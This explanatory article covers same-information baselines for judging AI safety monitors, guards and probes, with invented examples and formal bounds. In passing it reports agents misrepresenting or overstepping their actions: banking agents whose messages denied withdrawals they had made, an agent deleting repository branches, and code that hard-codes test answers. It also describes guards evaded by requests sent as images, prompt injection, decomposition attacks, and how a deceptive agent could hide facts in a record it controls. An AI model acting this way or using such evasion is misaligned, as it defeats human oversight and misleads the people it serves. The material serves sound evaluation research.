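# Same-information baselines: testing whether an AI safety evaluation method adds value

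## What a baseline is for and what it must be allowed to see

A same-information baseline is a simpler method that receives every input a proposed method receives. In AI safety research, it tests whether a new way of detecting bad behaviour adds anything that a plain rule or a small statistical model would not. Papers usually report how much a new detector outperforms a simpler method. That margin can come from using the inputs better or from having better inputs. If the correct answer depends on a permission record that only the new detector receives, the simpler method is bound to do worse.

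### Monitors, guards, probes and labels

A monitor reads a record of an AI's behaviour and judges whether something is wrong. The record might be a conversation, the model's written reasoning, or the log of an agent (a language model that uses software tools such as a mail client or a payment service). Many monitors are themselves language models instructed to look for a particular kind of harm.

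A guard is a monitor that can block a request or an action before it takes effect. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the guard is a classifier that checks each tool call so that the user doesn't have to approve it. This mode is now the standard setting on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The accidents such a guard should prevent can be mundane. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository.

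A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language-model classifier. Google has since put probes of this kind into its Gemini products.

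To score any of these systems, an evaluator needs labels, which are the correct answers for the test cases. Sometimes code assigns them. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated businesses, applies 53 fixed rules that check, for example, the order of events and whether the details an agent submitted match the ones it had confirmed. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attack requests that Kramár and colleagues used. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within what their users authorised, a language-model judge assigns the labels after reading the agent's whole trajectory and evidence about the resulting state of the system. A human annotator who checked 100 trajectories agreed with the judge on 97% of the authorisation labels.

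The source of a label determines what information a monitor needs to be right. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. For instruction following, one of the paper's eleven categories, the label depends on the model's final response, which the monitor never receives. The best score any system reached in that category was 39 out of 100, lower than in every other category, and the missing response may be part of the reason.

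### How to read a score

Suppose a test set holds 10 bad actions and 10 good ones, and a detector flags 8 of the bad ones and 1 of the good ones. Its recall, the share of bad actions it flags, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of good actions it flags, is 10%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of good actions passed, here (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%. Guessing gives 50%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 8 of 9. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.84.

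All of these figures describe a detector at one threshold. Most detectors output a graded score, and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well that score ranks bad cases above good ones, regardless of threshold. It equals the chance that a random bad case scores above a random good one. If two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two good ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the bad case scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

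A score like this means little until we know what a method that ignores its input would get. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated this for R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to judge whether stored records of agent behaviour are unsafe. Of its 571 records, 52.7% are labelled "unsafe". A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to that share, π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π), or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. Under balanced accuracy, the constant answer scores 0.5, which is the right score for a method that cannot tell the two apart.

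Another problem is that most alerts can be false when bad actions are rare. If only 20 of 1,000 actions are bad, the detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate raises 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found the same problem with a real detector, which had an AUROC of 0.879 but raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions contained an attack.

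### An invented example: 1,000 payments

In a made-up example, an AI agent that handles a company's bills proposes 1,000 payments. Each account has a spending limit, stored in the company's account records, and exactly half of the payments exceed their account's limit. The transcript of the agent's work includes the amount of each payment but never the limit. Amounts are distributed the same way in both halves, so a $4,000 payment is as likely to exceed its limit as not.

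| Method | Input | Over-limit payments caught (of 500) | Permitted payments passed (of 500) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | Transcript | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Language-model monitor | Transcript and account record | 470 | 450 | 92% |
| One-line rule: flag if amount > limit | Transcript and account record | 495 | 495 | 99% |

A paper with only the first two rows could report a 42-point advantage for the language model. But the transcript contains nothing that separates the two classes, so the baseline could not have done better than chance, and the language model would also have scored 50% without the record. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) proves a general ceiling of this kind. The third row shows that giving the record to a simple rule raises the score from 50% to 99%, an information gap of 49 points. Replacing the rule with the language model while keeping the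 inputs the same lowers the score from 99% to 92%, a method gap of minus 7 points. The two gaps add up to the reported 42 points. A company that bought the monitor because of that number would get 80 errors, while the one-line rule makes 10.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports a real parallel from banking. Language-model agents handled requests under a bank's conduct rules and broke those rules in 287 episodes. In 26.1% of these, two language-model judges agreed that the agent's message denied the action it had taken. In several cases, the agent submitted a withdrawal and then sent the customer a message correcting the calculation behind it. A reviewer who saw only the messages would have recorded a correct refusal. The customer's script assumed that the agent had refused, which may have prompted some of these denials, so the rate may not carry over to ordinary use.

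The rule's 99% score is realistic only if a deployed system could also read the account record. If an evaluation supplies a field that no deployed system would have, that field is granted information, and the monitor's score is as unrealistic as the rule's.

### Three simple baselines

A rule applies a fixed test to machine-readable fields and needs no training. The rules in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) use the current contents of a database to determine whether an agent may make a change, such as modifying a basic-economy flight booking. Across 100 runs, an agent without any check made 26 forbidden changes, and an agent behind a gate that refused such changes made none. The count used the same rules as the gate, so the zero mostly confirms that the gate worked, and neither can detect violations that no rule covers.

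Structured extraction is for cases where the facts are in prose. A program, often a language model, turns the text into named fields such as recipient, amount and permission, and a fixed rule then checks the fields. If the agent writes "send the landlord the usual rent plus forty", the program has to turn that into a number before the rule can compare it with a limit. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a system that vets the tools AI agents use, compares logic rules with a language model on facts in this normalised form, under an explicit written policy. This kind of check can still fail if a rule is mistaken, an exception is missing or a fact is incomplete. If a language-model monitor beats a rule alone but only ties with extraction plus a rule, the monitor helps by reading the text, and its judgement adds nothing.

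Small text classifiers learn from labelled examples. The usual one counts the words and two-word phrases in a text, gives more weight to those that are rare across the collection (TF-IDF), and fits a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the counts into a probability. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), it reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on detecting toxic text and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. A score of 0.95 on such a task therefore doesn't show that a probe found anything inside the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by crediting a probe only with its margin over the strongest baseline without access to the activations.

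It is sometimes hard to say whether a baseline has the same information as the monitor, because background knowledge is also information. Xu gave nine language-model monitors single responses from an assistant that sometimes leaked a value from another customer's data. When the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address, a 20-line check scored 100% and the language models averaged 60.9%. The check had a list of the possible values for each field, which the models lacked. Xu still considers the comparison fair, because general knowledge is enough to tell that "O+" is not an address. In a control condition, the leak could be detected only by knowing how the test program drew its values, and Xu attributes the models' whole shortfall there to missing knowledge. It seems right to let a baseline use a fact in a more convenient form than the monitor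 does, as long as the monitor has some way to reach the same fact.

### Baselines that test the benchmark

Researchers also deliberately withhold part of the input from some baselines. These partial-input baselines test whether a model can guess a benchmark's labels without doing the task. The procedure, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe it in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, is to choose a part of the input, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new model from scratch on what is left, and test it. Their main case is SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A model given both sentences got 88.28% right. A model given only the second got 70.10%, far above the roughly one third expected from guessing, so the wording of the second sentence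 is often enough to predict the answer.

A partial-input baseline that fails is harder to interpret than one that succeeds, because the failure rules out only one shortcut. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI in which the first sentence was the name of the label and each second sentence appeared three times, once with each label. A model given only the second sentence can do no better than chance on this dataset, but a model given both can score 100% by copying the first. Some tests use an extreme partial-input baseline, called a blind baseline, which never sees the object the task is about, such as the model that an auditing tool is meant to examine.

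The transcript-only baseline in the payment example is a partial-input baseline. Its 50% score is a good sign for the benchmark, because it suggests that neither the amounts nor the agent's phrasing reveals the labels, but it isn't evidence about the monitor. Partial-input and same-information baselines are easy to confuse, and doing so is tempting because a low score makes the benchmark look sound and the new method look strong. To find out whether the method adds value, researchers need a same-information baseline, and they should make it as strong as they can.

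### What else has to match

A comparison between two methods can be unfair even when both receive identical inputs. Training labels are the largest source of imbalance. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, report that their probe catches 93.1% of harmful passages in agent logs, against 72.7% for a language model that reads the text. The probe was trained on about a million passages labelled by a language-model judge, which worked through a chart of policy questions in many separate calls, whereas the competing language model had only a prompt and one call per passage. Some of the 20-point gap may reflect the probe's training to predict that particular judge. On a separate set of short requests, all three language models in the study did better than the probe at false-positive rates below 10%. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar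 (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, avoid the problem by training their text classifiers on the same examples as their probes.

Differences in tuning effort are easier to overlook. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data, while their language-model classifiers used one fixed prompt. They tried eight other prompts and found no significant improvement. The restarts reduced the probes' test error by 0.008 on average, compared with a difference of 0.039 between the best probe design and a plain linear one, so the imbalance was real but small. Tuning could matter more in Yan and colleagues' comparison. Their monitor had 17,812 training examples and a threshold chosen on validation data, while the general-purpose language models had the same input fields but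 no training or calibration for the task. With narrowly worded criteria, the monitor averaged 69.57 and the best of these models averaged 68.25, a difference that tuning alone could produce.

The baseline and the method must be scored on the same test cases, including those where either fails to give a usable answer. When Wang and colleagues reran InjecAgent, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the text an agent's tools return, the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models. Scoring only valid outputs would have compared the models on different cases, so they also computed how far each score could move if every invalid output counted as safe or as a successful attack. Precision and F1 also depend on the share of test samples that are attacks, which ranged from 16% to 86% across the eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited. This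 makes the two metrics useless for comparing detectors across papers.

Finally, both methods need thresholds that give the same false-alarm rate, because any monitor catches more if it flags more. Mishra and colleagues tested whether probes detect harmful prompts better than the model's own refusals do. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. Probes that read the activations just before the reply then caught 44% of harmful prompts, while refusals caught 32%, though part of the gain came from evasive replies that the study's keyword test had not counted as refusals. The threshold should also come from data outside the test set, as in Abbasi and colleagues' experiments, because people who run monitors in practice don't have the correct answers to tune them on.

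## Formal results: how much of a performance gap missing information can explain

In the payment example, the simple baseline scored 50% because nothing in the transcript separated over-limit payments from permitted ones. Real transcripts usually contain some evidence. For instance, large payments may exceed their limits more often than small ones, so a baseline that reads only the transcript can beat chance. Its score still has a maximum, which we can calculate with a few definitions.

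### A ceiling on balanced accuracy

Suppose the 1,000 payments now fall into three size bands. Within each band, the transcripts of over-limit and permitted payments look alike.

| Amount | Over-limit payments (of 500) | Permitted payments (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| $1,000 to $5,000 | 150 | 200 |
| Over $5,000 | 250 | 100 |

Total-variation distance (TV) measures how different the good and bad cases look in a given input. It is the largest difference, across all possible groups of transcripts, between the share of good cases that fall in the group and the share of bad cases that do. TV ranges from 0, when good and bad cases look identical, to 1, when they never look alike. Here the group with the largest difference is payments of $5,000 or less, which make up 80% of permitted payments and 50% of over-limit ones, so TV is 0.3.

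Xu proves that no monitor reading a given input can have a balanced accuracy above 1/2 + TV/2. The proof is short:

1. A monitor divides all possible transcripts into those it passes, which we can call group A, and those it flags.
2. Write P₀(A) for the share of good cases in A and P₁(A) for the share of bad cases in A. The monitor passes P₀(A) of the good cases and catches 1 − P₁(A) of the bad ones.
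3. Its balanced accuracy is the average of these, which equals 1/2 + [P₀(A) − P₁(A)]/2.
4. The bracket is the difference in shares for one particular group. TV is the largest such difference, so the balanced accuracy is at most 1/2 + TV/2.

Using a monitor that makes some decisions at random is equivalent to choosing at random among monitors that don't. Its balanced accuracy is an average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them. A monitor reaches the ceiling by flagging every transcript that is more common among bad cases than among good ones (the likelihood-ratio test). In the example, this means flagging payments over $5,000, which catches 250 of 500 over-limit payments and passes 400 of 500 permitted ones, for a balanced accuracy of 65%.

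The proof doesn't depend on the monitor's size, training or prompt, so the same ceiling applies to a word counter and to any language model, however capable. It also applies to a monitor that reads only a summary of the transcript, because summarizing the transcript and then applying a rule to the summary is itself a rule applied to the transcript.

Suppose a paper compares a transcript-only baseline that scores 60% with a monitor that also reads the account record and scores 92%. No method that reads only the transcript can exceed 65%, so at least 27 of the 32 points are out of reach for any such method. The other 5 points are the distance between this baseline and the best possible transcript-only baseline, not a measure of the monitor's skill. Measuring that skill requires a baseline with the same information as the monitor. The one-line rule with access to the record scores 99%, so the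 method gap is still minus 7 points.

A score from a finite test can exceed the ceiling by chance. With 500 payments of each kind, the standard error of the best rule's score is about 1.4 points. In Xu's experiment, where TV was 0, nine language models averaged 0.6 points above the ceiling.

### The same limit for recall and AUROC

The inequality is classical, as Xu acknowledges. In a version known as Le Cam's lemma, the smallest possible sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate is 1 − TV. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era* (2025) discusses this version for AI-generated images. Recall can therefore be at most the false-positive rate plus TV. If a guard may flag only 1% of good actions and its input has a TV of 0.3, it can catch at most 31% of bad ones. The real limit is often much lower. In the payment example, large payments are 2.5 times as common among over-limit payments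 as among permitted ones, so a guard with a 1% false-positive rate can catch only 2.5% of over-limit payments.

AUROC has a matching limit of 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.755 when TV is 0.3. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that people can read too much into such limits, because a detector may see more than one sample, such as many posts from a social media account that might be a bot. TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. In the payment example, suppose every account's payments are either all over the limit or all permitted. Two independent payments from the same account then give a TV of 0.39, which raises the ceiling from 65% to 69.5%. So a monitor that reads an account's history has more information than a baseline that reads one transcript at a time, even if both read the same kind of document.

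### Knowledge and utilisation

To reach the ceiling, a monitor has to know which transcripts are more common among bad cases. Xu allows for missing knowledge by considering a restricted class of monitors, H, such as all those that someone could build using only general knowledge. TV_H is the largest difference in shares among the groups that monitors in H can pick out. Repeating the proof gives them a ceiling of 1/2 + TV_H/2. The distance between a monitor M in this class and a perfect score then has three parts:

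1 − BA(M) = [1/2 − TV/2] + [(TV − TV_H)/2] + [1/2 + TV_H/2 − BA(M)]

The irreducible term, 1/2 − TV/2, is the loss that no reader of this input could avoid. The knowledge term, (TV − TV_H)/2, is the additional loss that arises because monitors in H lack relevant facts. The utilisation term is the remaining loss, which M could have avoided with the input and background knowledge it had.

Suppose the baseline's designers know that payments under $1,000 are routine but cannot know that $5,000 is a useful cut-off. Their best rule flags every payment of $1,000 or more. It catches 400 of 500 over-limit payments and passes 200 of 500 permitted ones, so its accuracy is 60%. Of the 40-point shortfall, 35 points are irreducible, 5 are due to knowledge and none are due to utilisation. If the designers had written a rule that scored 55%, the extra 5 points of shortfall would be due to utilisation.

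Under this split, a mechanical baseline is fair if monitors in H could draw the distinction it uses, and privileged if it depends on a fact they couldn't have. In Xu's wrong-type leaks, such as a blood group in place of an address, TV and TV_H are both 1. The language models' average shortfall of 39.1 points is therefore entirely due to utilisation, and the 20-line membership check is a fair baseline.

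In the control condition, the leak was one designated value from the correct field's own list. TV was again 1 but TV_H was 0, so missing knowledge accounted for the entire 50-point shortfall. A rule with the designated value written into it would have scored 100%, but it would have used privileged information. The membership check, which lacked that information, scored 50.0%, and the language models averaged 49.8%.

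The weak point is the choice of H. If H contains every possible monitor, the knowledge term disappears, and if it contains only M, the utilisation term disappears. Xu defends a particular H by appealing to what language models can be expected to know. That is convincing for blood groups and addresses, but it would be harder to settle what a model can be expected to know about a company's unwritten payment customs. Training data matters too, since a monitor with labelled examples could learn the $5,000 cut-off from them.

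### Usable information

TV also doesn't depend on how hard an input is to read. Encrypting every transcript leaves TV unchanged, though no practical monitor could then use the transcripts. A baseline can therefore receive every input a monitor receives and still be unable to use the important one.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, address this by defining information relative to what an observer can compute. (Their first author is Yilun Xu, a different person from the Xin Xu who wrote *The Oversight Gap*.) They start with a predictive family V, a set of allowed predictors such as all logistic regressions. Each predictor takes an input X and assigns probabilities to the possible labels Y. The V-entropy H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average of −log(probability assigned to the correct label) that the family can achieve, and H_V(Y)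 is the same quantity when the predictors don't see X. Usable information, or V-information, is the improvement:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is bits. A yes-or-no label that is "yes" half the time has 1 bit of uncertainty. An input has 1 bit of usable information about that label if some member of V can use it to predict the label perfectly, and 0 bits if no member can use it to do better than chance. If V contains all possible predictors, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure, which puts no limit on the observer's computing power. The definition also requires V to include predictors that ignore their input, so usable information is never negative.

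Processing an input can never increase its Shannon information about a label, but it can increase its usable information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the processing only makes existing information easier to use.

Suppose researchers use a word-count classifier as the baseline and give it both the transcript and the account record. It has the same Shannon information as the one-line rule, but it treats "$4,312" and "$4,000" as two unrelated words. It might learn that some limits are riskier than others, but it cannot check whether an amount exceeds a limit. A language-model monitor could beat it by a wide margin for that reason alone. The researchers could still truthfully report that both methods received the same inputs, even though the baseline could not make the decisive comparison. Structured extraction fixes this by turning the text into numbers that a rule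 can compare.

### Subtracting a baseline or conditioning on it

Researchers who study probes often report the probe's score minus a baseline's score. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, show that this can hide what a probe adds. Let φ be the signal under study, such as the activations in one layer of a model, and let B be the baseline signal. With log loss as the score, there are two ways to compare them:

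- **Subtraction:** I_V(φ→Y) − I_V(B→Y). One probe trains on φ alone and another on B alone.
- **Conditioning:** I_V(φ→Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, φ). One probe trains on B and φ together, and another on B with zeros in place of φ.

They disagree in the following invented case. An agent takes 500 email actions and 500 file actions, and half of each kind are violations. A text classifier (B) labels every email action correctly but does no better than chance on file actions. A probe (φ) does the reverse.

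| Signal | Balanced accuracy | Remaining uncertainty | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Text classifier | 75% | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Probe | 75% | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Both | 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Subtraction gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, as if the probe added nothing. Conditioning gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits, because the probe removes all the uncertainty that the classifier leaves. If the probe had instead recognised exactly the same email violations as the classifier, both calculations would give 0, so subtraction cannot distinguish a probe that duplicates the baseline from one that complements it.

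In theory, conditioning never gives a lower value than subtraction. Both start from H_V(Y|B). Subtraction takes away H_V(Y|φ), and conditioning takes away H_V(Y|B, φ), which cannot be larger because a predictor with both signals can ignore B. A positive margin over a baseline is therefore good evidence that the new signal adds something, but a margin of zero is not evidence that it adds nothing. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* credits a probe only with its margin over the strongest baseline, which is cautious because that margin can understate what the probe adds.

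Hewitt and colleagues applied both formulas to two older language models, ELMo and RoBERTa, to find out where in the network a word's part of speech is easiest to read. Their baseline was the word's vector before the model had taken any context into account. In ELMo, subtraction showed a drop from 0.20 bits in the first context-sensitive layer to 0.16 in the second, while conditioning showed a drop from 0.22 to 0.20. About half of the drop under subtraction was therefore a loss of information that the word itself already supplied. In RoBERTa, too, the part-of-speech information that the word alone doesn't supply lasted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. For sentiment, the two formulas gave almost the same results. One sentiment figure for ELMo was lower under conditioning, at 0.17 bits against 0.18. That is impossible in theory, so differences of 0.01 bits are probably estimation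 or rounding error.

Which formula to use depends on the decision. A company that can run only one monitor should compare the monitors' separate scores, while one that already runs a text classifier should measure what a probe adds given the classifier's output. A fixed model computes its activations from the text, so if the probe improves on a classifier that sees the full text, it has easier access to the same information rather than new information. A linear probe's failure also doesn't prove that the label is absent from the activations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation may encode a label so nonlinearly that it has high Shannon information but little usable information.

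### Monitoring reasoning or monitoring actions

Some monitors read an agent's written reasoning and others read its actions, so comparisons between them have unequal inputs by design. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out how much this can matter. They write X for the prompt, Z for the reasoning, O for the action or answer that follows, and Y for the label, which they assume depends only on the prompt and the action. An example is whether a piece of code cheats on its tests. For ideal monitors, they prove that

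0 ≤ accuracy from X and O − accuracy from X and Z ≤ √(2 × I(Y;O|X,Z))

Here I(Y;O|X,Z) is the Shannon information, in nats, that the action gives about the label to someone who has already read the prompt and the reasoning. One bit is 0.693 nats.

The difference in accuracy cannot be negative because an action monitor can give the best verdict for each action, while a reasoning monitor must give one verdict for all the actions that might follow. For the upper limit, the difference is at most the average distance between the label probabilities that the two monitors would assign. That distance is in turn limited by the square root of the information, by a standard result called Pinsker's inequality.

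The gap can be large only if the reasoning leaves several actions plausible and the label differs among them. For example, if an agent writes "I'll pay the supplier now" without giving the amount, its reasoning may leave open whether the payment will exceed the limit. In an example from Anwar and colleagues, the reasoning describes a correct recursive algorithm, but the program may still run out of stack memory and crash because of a detail in the code, such as copying a large matrix at every call. The instruction-following category in *OwlSight* is another such case, because its label depends on a response that the monitor never receives.

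The upper limit is loose. With a yes-or-no label, the ideal reasoning monitor is right at least half the time, so the gap can never exceed 50 points. The formula allows a gap that large once the missing information reaches 0.125 nats (0.18 bits), so it is useful only when the reasoning nearly determines the label. A separate calculation gives the minimum information the reasoning must contain for a given accuracy. If the label has 1 bit of uncertainty given the prompt, the reasoning must supply at least 0.119 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%.

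In practice, a reasoning monitor can still beat an action monitor. For example, an agent may write plainly that it will hard-code the expected answers, while its code is long and hard to follow. The reasoning then gives a limited monitor more usable information, even though it contains less Shannon information about the label. So a win for the reasoning monitor doesn't show that the reasoning contained evidence the code lacked.

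The inequality also depends on the label being a fact about the action. If the label is whether the model realised it was being tested, the reasoning might well contain evidence that isn't in any action. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their framework covers such labels.

### When an added monitor distinguishes anything new

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a condition for when another monitor can add information. Each monitor sorts all possible cases into groups whose members it cannot tell apart, so its verdict must be the same for every case in a group. Several monitors together can tell two cases apart if at least one of them can, and the finer sorting that results is called their join. An added monitor makes the join finer if and only if it separates some pair of cases that no existing monitor separates.

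Suppose one monitor sees only the amount of a payment. A $4,000 payment looks the same to it whether the account's limit is $3,000 or $5,000. Adding a monitor that sees only the limit lets the system tell these cases apart, but only if the system combines the two numbers. If each monitor passes on only a yes-or-no verdict, the system can't compare the amount with the limit. Running the same judge ten times doesn't let the system distinguish any more cases, and ten different monitors that all read only the transcript remain under the 65% ceiling.

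The condition is necessary for better detection but not sufficient. A monitor that sees the time of day can tell many payments apart, but this doesn't help if the time is unrelated to the limit. To be useful, the monitor must separate good cases from bad ones that the other monitors confuse with them. Conditional usable information measures how much it helps.

Mahran assumes that a monitor either separates two cases or doesn't, but notes that real discrimination is noisy and comes in degrees. Applying the condition to language models raises another problem, because under Mahran's definitions a system that can copy its input word for word separates every input from every other. Most language models can copy a transcript of moderate length, so a second model reading the same transcript would count as adding nothing, even though it may notice violations that the first one missed. The condition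 is therefore more useful for deciding which records to collect than for deciding which models should read them.

If an agent that might deceive its monitors controls one record, it can use that record to hide only differences that every other record misses, provided the evaluator checks the records against each other and the agent cannot affect the others. For example, if a bank log lists amounts but not reasons, the agent could lie in its transcript about why it made a payment without being caught, but not about how much it paid.

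### Why TV is rarely known

The 27-point figure was easy to calculate because the example specified the distribution of amounts. To know TV in an experiment, Xu had to construct the data. The test program draws two values from the same list and assigns one to the user and the other to another customer, with equal probability either way. The displayed value then has the same distribution whether or not it is a leak, so TV is 0. In a chosen fraction λ of cases, the program instead takes the leaked value from a different field's list. The lists don't overlap, so TV is exactly λ.

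An earlier version of the benchmark used handwritten pairs of values. Two language-model judges approved all 40 domains as impossible to decide from a single response, but a monitor could beat chance by flagging large values, because the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs that had a natural order. Three of Xu's findings no longer held after the correction.

TV can be above 0 even when the input omits the fact that defines the label. A transcript without the spending limit can never prove that a particular payment exceeded it, but the size bands still gave a TV of 0.3.

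On real data, a monitor's score gives only a lower limit on TV. Rearranging the inequality gives TV ≥ 2 × BA − 1, so if a baseline's true score is 60%, TV is at least 0.2. The ceiling requires an upper limit on TV, which no score can provide, because a better reader might find a pattern that every method so far has missed. Feng and colleagues found the same problem with partial-input baselines that fail. Counting how often each transcript occurs doesn't work either, because long transcripts are almost all unique, so the good and bad samples never overlap and the estimate is 1 whatever the true value.

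Usable information is much easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that for typical families the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, although richer families need more of them. The estimate applies only to the chosen family. If logistic regression can extract 0.1 bits from a transcript, that does not limit what a language model could extract. For most real benchmarks, researchers therefore cannot calculate how many points the simple method could not have scored without the missing input. The practical alternative is to give it that input and measure how much its score rises.

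## Comparisons with unequal inputs

Many published comparisons give one side more information than the other. In some, the baseline receives too little information, like the transcript-only classifier in the payment example. In others, the evaluator gives the proposed method information it would never have in actual use, such as the correct answer to the question the monitored model was working on. Either mistake can make the proposed method look better than it is, even when every reported number is accurate.

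### Text guards and requests sent as images

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested guards that screen requests before they reach a model that accepts both text and images. They sent each of 100 harmful requests twice, once as ordinary text and once as a picture of the same words. Each picture came with the same harmless sentence, telling the model to answer the question in the image. Two of the guards, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, read only text, while GuardReasoner-VL reads text and images.

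| Guard | Reads | Blocked as text (of 100) | Blocked as pictures (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 81 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Text and images | 99 | 99 |

Both text guards could tell harmful requests from harmless ones when the requests arrived as text. WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests and 13 of the 100 ordinary harmless ones, and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 and 1. As a check on the picture results, Zhang and colleagues also sent pictures of the 100 ordinary harmless requests and of 100 that sound dangerous but aren't. The guards passed all 300 pictures, harmful and harmless. An inaccurate guard would normally block some and pass others, because its mistakes vary with the input, so the last column alone doesn't show that these guards are poor judges of harm.

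The test program removed the image before calling either text guard, so the zeros can't be explained by a guard looking at every picture and finding it harmless. Each guard received the same harmless sentence every time. In the terms of the previous section, TV was 0, so no method with that input could have had a balanced accuracy above 50%. The guards' zeros therefore don't measure how well they judge requests that they can read.

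The text column also allows a rough same-information comparison. If a program had read the words in each picture and passed them to WildGuard without errors, WildGuard would have received the same 100 requests that it had blocked as text, one more than GuardReasoner-VL blocked. So on these pictures, the 99-point difference comes from information, and the method gap is about minus 1 point. This calculation wouldn't apply to a photograph that is dangerous because of what it shows rather than what is written in it. WildGuard also wrongly blocked 78 of the 100 dangerous-sounding harmless requests when they arrived as text.

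### Content guards on agent benchmarks

A guard may receive the whole transcript but not the criteria for a violation. This is harder to notice than a text-only guard's lack of image input, which is easy to spot in the test program. Developers train content guards to recognise categories of harmful material, such as instructions for violence, but the labels in agent benchmarks often depend on other criteria, such as whether the user asked for an action or whether a company's policy allows it.

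*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new guard of the same name and compares it with three off-the-shelf content guards on two sets of agent actions. On TS-Bench-Harm, which draws on tasks that ask an agent to do something harmful, all three content guards beat StepGuard, with F1 scores of 77.3 to 82.4 against its 75.2. TS-Bench-Dojo draws on AgentDojo, a test environment in which text returned by a tool contains an instruction that the user never gave (a prompt injection). On this set, the content guards scored 0, 9.6 and 26.1, while StepGuard scored 93.0.

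Much of StepGuard's large lead in the second comparison has little to do with its design. The researchers built StepGuard from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model that scored 72.6 without any further training, so it could already find much of the evidence. The content guards were checking for the wrong kind of violation. An injected instruction might lead the agent to send an ordinary-looking email or payment, which is a violation only because the user didn't ask for it.

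*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) shows how much the definition of a violation can matter. The benchmark includes 2,828 transcripts that contain an injected instruction. The agent obeys the instruction in the transcripts labelled harmful and ignores it in those labelled benign, so a monitor that searches for malicious content will find some in both groups.

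Gemma 4 performed two versions of the monitoring task, both with the full conversation so far. One version asked it to rate the malicious intent of the tasks taken together, after every message. The other asked it to rate the agent's latest action, after each of the agent's messages. The first had an AUROC of 0.521, barely better than guessing, and the second had an AUROC of 0.985. Both monitors had the same evidence in the transcript, but the second had a much better description of what to look for.

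If the new method receives the definition used to assign the labels, through its prompt or its training data, and the baseline does not, their inputs are unequal even if both receive the full transcript.

### Giving the guard the same policy

The obvious fix is to give the guard the benchmark's policy, if that policy is written down. Pramod and colleagues tested this by running Llama Guard 4 once with its own harm categories and once with the benchmark's policy list instead. They tested it on injections and on decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. Recall here is the highest the guard could reach while flagging at most 10% of benign transcripts.

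| Llama Guard 4 | Decomposition: AUROC | Decomposition: recall | Injection: AUROC | Injection: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own categories | 0.913 | 83.4% | 0.803 | 49.1% |
| The benchmark's policy list | 0.928 | 89.5% | 0.802 | 52.0% |

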